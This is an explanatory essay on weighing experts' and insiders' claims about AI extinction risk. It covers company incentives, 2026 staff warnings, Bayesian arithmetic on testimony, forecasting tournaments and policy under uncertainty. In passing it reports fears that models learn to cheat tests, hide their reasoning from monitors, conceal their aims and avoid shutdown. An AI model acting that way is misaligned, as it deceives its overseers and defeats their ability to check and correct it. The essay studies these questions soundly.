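AI researchers may be cautious in a similar way, which would help explain why so many of their forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. But such caution fits their views on catastrophe less well. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction based on an abstract argument isn't holding back until she has a good model. The caution that Brysse and colleagues describe is more likely to affect what she writes in a paper or tells a reporter than how she answers an anonymous survey.

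### Do companies gain from calm or from alarm?

The companies that build AI have a more obvious reason to play down the danger. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, looked at how the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries had promoted doubt about the harm they did. He thought most scepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest, but that large companies could develop a strong profit motive for spreading it, to avoid regulation. He expected that they would probably succeed, because the subject is uncertain and there were already plenty of sceptics.

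Some executives have since talked as Baum's argument would predict. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, compared companies' public statements. Its *Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) notes that the leaders of Google DeepMind regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, whereas the leaders of its parent company, Google, do not. It also found that Sam Altman, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, sounded more optimistic than before. He told Congress that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership, though he could have opposed such a rule while remaining just as worried in private.

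Baum's comparison with tobacco breaks down because AI makers, unlike cigarette makers, have signed a statement that their product might wipe out humanity. Critics say they raise the alarm because it is good for business. Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to sell shares to the public soon, and sceptics quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* say that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth a large investment. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, thinks doomsday scenarios help the companies recruit "certain types of folks", according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball goes further and argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. That can't be the whole history, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about extinction by AI years before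 OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

The marketing theory also fits Coxon badly. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He could still have wanted fame, but he had given up his stake in the company's share price.

How much a company gains from a warning depends on what the warning is about. A chief executive who says that AI in general may one day be dangerous loses few sales and may even make the product sound impressive. An employee who says that the model due out next month isn't safe could cost the company a great deal. Staff warnings about the next release therefore deserve more trust than warnings about superintelligence, which the company would be glad to hear.

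### What insiders said in 2026

Coxon wrote in his post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two of his former colleagues who supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

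Even if Coxon is right, this isn't pluralistic ignorance, because his colleagues talked about their fears at work and knew that others shared them. Only outsiders would have been unaware, and they had been told a good deal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a public event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, in 2023 published a 22% probability of an AI takeover. Executives may have softened their tone in interviews, but the most prominent of them had not hidden their estimates.

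Perhaps the numbers were misleading. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Readers could have misread Hubinger's figure by taking it as a measured risk, which is more precise than he can have meant, or as a figure of speech, when he was serious.

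Marks's remark about seniority has at least three explanations. Senior staff may be more worried because they see more of the unreleased models. They may simply feel freer to admit their worry. Or they may have been worried from the start, since Anthropic was founded by people already worried about AI and many early employees joined for that reason. Their fear would be good evidence of danger under the first explanation but much weaker evidence under the third.

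Coxon later told the BBC that some of his colleagues were considering buying land because they feared the instability that AI could bring, according to Dnes.bg's *Работещите в сферата на ИИ са "искрено уплашени" за бъдещето на човечеството*, a Bulgarian account of the interview. This suggests that their fear is real, since people who only pretend to be afraid don't usually make such plans. Land wouldn't protect them from extinction, but it would be useful in a period of unemployment or disorder, which may be what they had in mind.

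The BBC also heard from people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and who answered the extinction claims with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian retelling of the BBC's September report. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought his fears were exaggerated because he offered so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that led to people's deaths.

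Laughter like this could make a worried colleague feel silly, as the confederates did in the waiting room. It could also express an honest opinion. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs an AI safety company, gave the BBC a third explanation, in which people can laugh at the news and still take the risk seriously. He said that people in the industry joked partly because they had heard these warnings for years, and nobody there had woken up the previous week thinking that AI would kill everyone.

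Neither the frightened insiders nor the amused ones are a fair sample. The interviews that Palisade Research filmed overrepresent safety staff. They are also a poor way to study silence, because anyone who agrees to talk on camera isn't keeping quiet. It would help to know how many people Palisade approached and how many refused.

In November the fears became more specific. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. The two main worries, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, were that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning behind explanations designed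 to satisfy the people who monitor them. Some staff thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

This kind of warning is especially bad for marketing, and it came from people with access to the evidence. But it was about releasing particular models, so we can't infer from it what probability the sources would give to extinction. We also can't judge how common the fear is from two dozen people out of the thousands who work at the two companies.

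### Has the silence broken?

Employees of AI companies speak more openly than they used to. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The two letters asked for different things, and the second took less courage to sign because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it too. But a boss's signature works much like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, because everyone learns at once that they can react without embarrassment.

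The break-in may have worked the same way. A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the break-in started a broader shift in thinking at the companies about how to build larger models safely. If so, Yudkowsky was too pessimistic in expecting no alarm, at least for the people closest to the technology.

Coxon's resignation drew far more public attention than those of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma, who had been saying much the same thing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth prominent exit or mass statement about safety from the leading companies since 2023. Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million in two days. Coxon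 passed 100 million within days.

Lichtenberg gives two explanations. One is that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them quickly was not a good thing, and other polls found at least 71% opposed to having one nearby, so many people were ready to hear dire claims about AI. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Lichtenberg points out that, either way, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

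If pluralistic ignorance had kept researchers quiet about their fears, then once it became safe to speak, their public statements should have changed a great deal and their anonymous answers hardly at all. New evidence should have changed both. Cybernews's poll of AI researchers in October 2026 showed no rise in their estimates since 2024. This fits pluralistic ignorance, but the poll was too small to settle the matter.

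The private mood inside the companies does seem to have changed. Axios's reporters had spoken to dozens of employees over several months and said in September that the employees sounded "increasingly spooked", which they wouldn't have if they had been equally frightened all along. Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had published his earlier estimate, so he had changed his mind rather than revealed an old fear.

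Politicians may fit the theory better. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the independent Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Going by YouGov's 2025 poll, most voters would have agreed with a senator who had that fear before the post, but the senator might well have expected them to laugh.

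## How should a listener weigh a confident dismissal or a confident warning?

People who fear ridicule, follow a crowd or have shares to sell may say the same thing about AI whatever the truth is. A listener learns something from a statement only if the speaker would probably have said something else had the facts been different.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper on how a layperson can choose between rival authorities, gives an example from medicine. In a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of company-sponsored studies did. The companies may have picked better drugs to study. Even so, a reader learns little from a favourable company-sponsored study, since nearly all of them are favourable, and much more from an unfavourable one.

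### What one statement is worth

Suppose a listener gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and then hears an expert dismiss it. Experts like him would dismiss the danger 80% of the time if AI is safe. Because alarm is embarrassing, they would also dismiss it 60% of the time if AI is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives:

P(danger | dismissal) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.077

The dismissal lowers her estimate from 10% to 7.7%. If such experts were franker and dismissed a real danger only 20% of the time, the same dismissal would lower her estimate to 2.7%. The expert might use the same words in the same confident voice in both cases.

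A campaigner's warning leaves her estimate at 10% if he would warn just as often in a safe world, however frightening his speech is.

Speakers are most informative when they say something they rarely say. If the campaigner warns 95% of the time when AI is dangerous and 90% of the time when it is safe, his warning raises the listener's estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. If he said he was no longer worried, her estimate would fall to 5.3%. By the same arithmetic, a habitual dismisser who admitted to being worried would raise it to 18%. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to turn out safe, so his alarm in 2026 is better evidence than another warning from Yudkowsky.

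All these percentages are guesses. A listener can improve her own guess by checking whether a speaker's views have changed with the evidence, for example whether he said the same thing after GPT-5's disappointing launch and after the Navier–Stokes proof.

A second dismissal may add a lot or nothing. After the frank expert has lowered the listener's estimate to 2.7%, an equally frank colleague who had studied the question separately would lower it to 0.7%. But suppose the colleague repeats the expert's view nine times in ten, whether or not it is true. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector and proves that his agreement leaves the estimate unchanged. The same holds if he agrees only 40% of the time, as long as he is no less likely to agree when the expert is wrong. His agreement does count, even without a separate study, if he looked hard for flaws in the expert's reasoning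 and found none.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. One reason to doubt it is that choosing whom to follow takes judgement, so a follower's choice of leader can itself be evidence. The philosopher Zach Barnett offers a test that is easier to apply, which is whether anyone could have predicted the agreement. Staff at an AI safety charity will predictably worry about AI, and an AI company's lobbyists predictably won't, so a listener learns little from agreement within either group.

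### Questions to put to a speaker

A listener who can follow the arguments should rely mainly on them, as *Argument screens off authority* recommends. On a subject with too much evidence for one person to check, she also has to judge the speaker, and some questions help:

- What probability do you give, to what outcome, and by when?
- How strong is the evidence for it, and how strong is the evidence against it?
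- What would change your mind?
- Which of your past forecasts have resolved, and how did they turn out?
- Which parts of this question does your expertise cover?

Asking for a number avoids a common misunderstanding about what words for probability mean. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* describes how the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "almost certainly not" meant and got very different answers. Asking for a date is just as important, because someone who calls AI catastrophe a fantasy may mean only that it won't happen soon.

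A single probability can hide how little the speaker knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, the chance of rolling a star is 33%. But you are sure of only one star in six (17%), and since only two sides are certainly blank, as many as four in six could have one (67%). Lohn suggests that experts state the strength of the evidence for catastrophe (C), the strength of the evidence against it (N), and their remaining ignorance, so that the three add up to 1. The probability is then:

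C / (C + N)

An expert who assigns 0.25 to evidence for catastrophe and 0.75 to evidence against it gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert who assigns 0.001 and 0.003 and counts the remaining 0.996 as ignorance. A minister would want to know which kind of expert she was hearing from. But the extra numbers are no easier to check than the probability, as Lohn admits, and the results depend heavily on how experts fill them in. If two independent experts assign 0.15 and 0.2 to evidence for catastrophe and count everything else as ignorance, their combined figure for catastrophe is 0.32. If they count everything else as evidence against catastrophe, it is about 0.04.

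Asking speakers what would change their minds also tests the estimates they have given. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. This person gives a crippling AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and says she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These answers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times her stated estimate. Either she would raise her estimate by less than she says, or she already thinks the risk is higher than one in a million.

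A layperson can check a track record even on a technical subject. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can assess it today, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. Similarly, anyone can now see which forecasters expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem. That record is good evidence of how well a speaker judges AI progress, but it provides little evidence about danger, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk.

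Nobody's expertise covers the whole question, which includes how training shapes an AI's goals, whether people would notice a fault in time, how governments would respond and how hard it is to kill everyone. A machine learning researcher knows more than most people about how training shapes an AI's goals, but may know no more than a layperson about how hard it is to kill everyone.

A listener who watches two experts debate can also notice whether one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a fair sign of greater expertise, even for a listener who can't judge the answers. He warns against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, because good debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those without knowing much.

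### Ways of asking that reduce the pressure

Researchers can also change how they ask, so that people have less reason to say what others want to hear. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Many of those experiments used general-knowledge questions with known answers. On AI catastrophe, a second round may increase agreement without improving accuracy.

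Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a real dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The real dissenter prompted more original thinking, while the devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for their existing view. An AI company that wants its plans criticised should therefore find someone who disagrees with them, rather than assign someone to argue against them.

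In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. In an experiment by Klein and two colleagues, premortems lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did. But people can become less confident without judging better, and imagining a disaster in detail can make it seem likelier than it is. A fair exercise on AI would have people imagine a catastrophe in 2040 and explain why it happened, then imagine that the world reached 2100 safely and explain why the warnings were wrong.

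Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward forecasters for reporting what they really believe. But someone who thinks about AI catastrophe may not have one definite belief. Suppose she is 75% confident in an argument that puts the risk at 0.1%, and 25% confident in one that puts it at 20%. Her best answer is the weighted average, 5.1%, although neither argument gives that figure. Over many such questions, averages like this would match how often the events happened, though sceptics may see them as leaning towards alarm.

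*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out a newer problem with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Anyone who enters a future tournament can look up the medians from the last one and start from those, so the forecasts might agree more closely without anyone having learned anything.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

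The most thorough attempt to settle the dispute by discussion was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 2022 tournament had failed to bring its two sides together, and some critics thought the participants hadn't really engaged with each other. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

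The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, argued online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
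|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

The two groups understood each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how often such systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future.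 The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. A sceptic's 0.12% therefore mostly reflects a belief that change will be slow. Several sceptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned, and one wrote that for them 1% was a high risk.

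Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out many less intelligent species, and was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find an AI that could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing whether its own peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers have found new evidence, but otherwise it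 is a cascade, in which people adopt a view because others have.

The groups were small, and the institute had picked them because they disagreed, so their stubbornness may not be typical. Scholars who join adversarial collaborations in other fields report somewhat more changes of belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars can usually run an experiment together, which is impossible for AI catastrophe.

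A 2025 pilot study by METR and the institute found the same pattern with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the figures rose to 20.5% and 18%, so the two groups nearly agreed. They still disagreed about what faster progress would do to the world. The experts' median probabilities for four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

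### Could an AI be the judge?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the ordinary questions in its ForecastBench test, where the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. A year earlier, the best language models probably couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. An AI doesn't face ridicule from colleagues or have a career to protect, so it might seem to be the impartial judge that the debate lacks.

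But an AI model is also subject to social influence. It learned from the writing of the people whose dispute it would be judging, and a company with a stake in the answer trained it. Ten models that learned from much the same text may also be close to Goldman's reflectors, in which case their agreement is worth little more than one model's opinion.

AI forecasters' record also covers the wrong kind of question. Forecasting contests ask about events that people can check within months, while a government would want to know how a particular law would change the risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested earlier models on "if this happens, how likely is that?" questions, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI about a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem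 that year, and by November it had solved two. Researchers could build a long-range record by training a model only on texts written before 1950 and scoring its forecasts for the decades since, but that record still wouldn't cover events without precedent.

If AI is dangerous because it hides its aims, a dangerous model would call the risk small, and so would a safe model that believed this. A model's reassurance would then be no better evidence than the campaigner's warning. A model can still help by finding past cases and flaws in arguments, because people can check those for themselves.

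### Why a low probability doesn't settle what to do

People insure their houses even though a fire is very unlikely. Whether they should depends on the size of the loss and the price of the insurance as well as the probability of a fire.

In a world of 8.3 billion people, a measure that removed a twentieth of the risk of extinction from AI would save, on average, about 500,000 lives if the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate, or 83 million if it is 20%, as the worried group estimates. If the measure did harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths, both groups should support it. If it caused 5 million deaths by delaying new medicines, it would be worth having only if the risk was above about 1.2%, and the groups would be right to disagree about it.

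One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. That is true only of cheap measures. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues more modestly that even a 1% chance that technology we might not survive will arrive within a decade justifies urgent research and precautions, but it doesn't specify the precautions.

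### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't do sums like these. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or her own judgement. For asteroids, forecasters have both cases and theory, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate the damage a large one would do. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, forecasters have only judgement, and their estimates vary by a factor of 100 or more. The two also argue that a government owes people a good explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that some forecasters' guess of 3% would be a poor reason to stop companies from releasing open AI models. They add that anyone who counts all the people who might ever live can rate extinction as so bad that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else.

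The sum above counts only people alive today, which avoids that last problem but not the others. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger replies that officials already rely on forecasts without stating them. A minister who does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were small. Hickman makes the same point about Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who write that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. A reader of their essay pointed out that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk.

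Hickman's best example of a useful forecast is the war in Ukraine. While newspapers contradicted one another about whether Russia would invade, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But Hickman picked this one success herself, and the forecasters could watch the troops gather.

Another reader pointed out that a forecast of AI catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, a problem that neither side fully answers. Some of the worried participants in 2023 lowered their estimates because they expected governments to act. If a government then cited the lower estimates as a reason not to act, it would remove the reason they were lower. Officials should therefore ask for two probabilities, one if they adopt a measure and one if they don't.

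Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a law by pointing to a figure of 3% or 0.38%. Their rule that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants restrictions is harder to defend as a general principle, because most countries expect drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who mentioned uncertainty agreed but added that the policies should also be good if the risk is high.

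Some policies may make sense whether the risk is low or high. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors. The two camps still disagreed about whether AI would transform the world within a decade. But according to an AI-written abstract of the essay, they agreed that governments should keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require openness and independent audits from developers, and prevent AI from improving itself without monitoring. People who put the risk at 0.1% and at 20% can both support these policies. A long pause in AI development would be a much greater sacrifice, and whether it is justified depends on the size of the risk, which they can't agree on.
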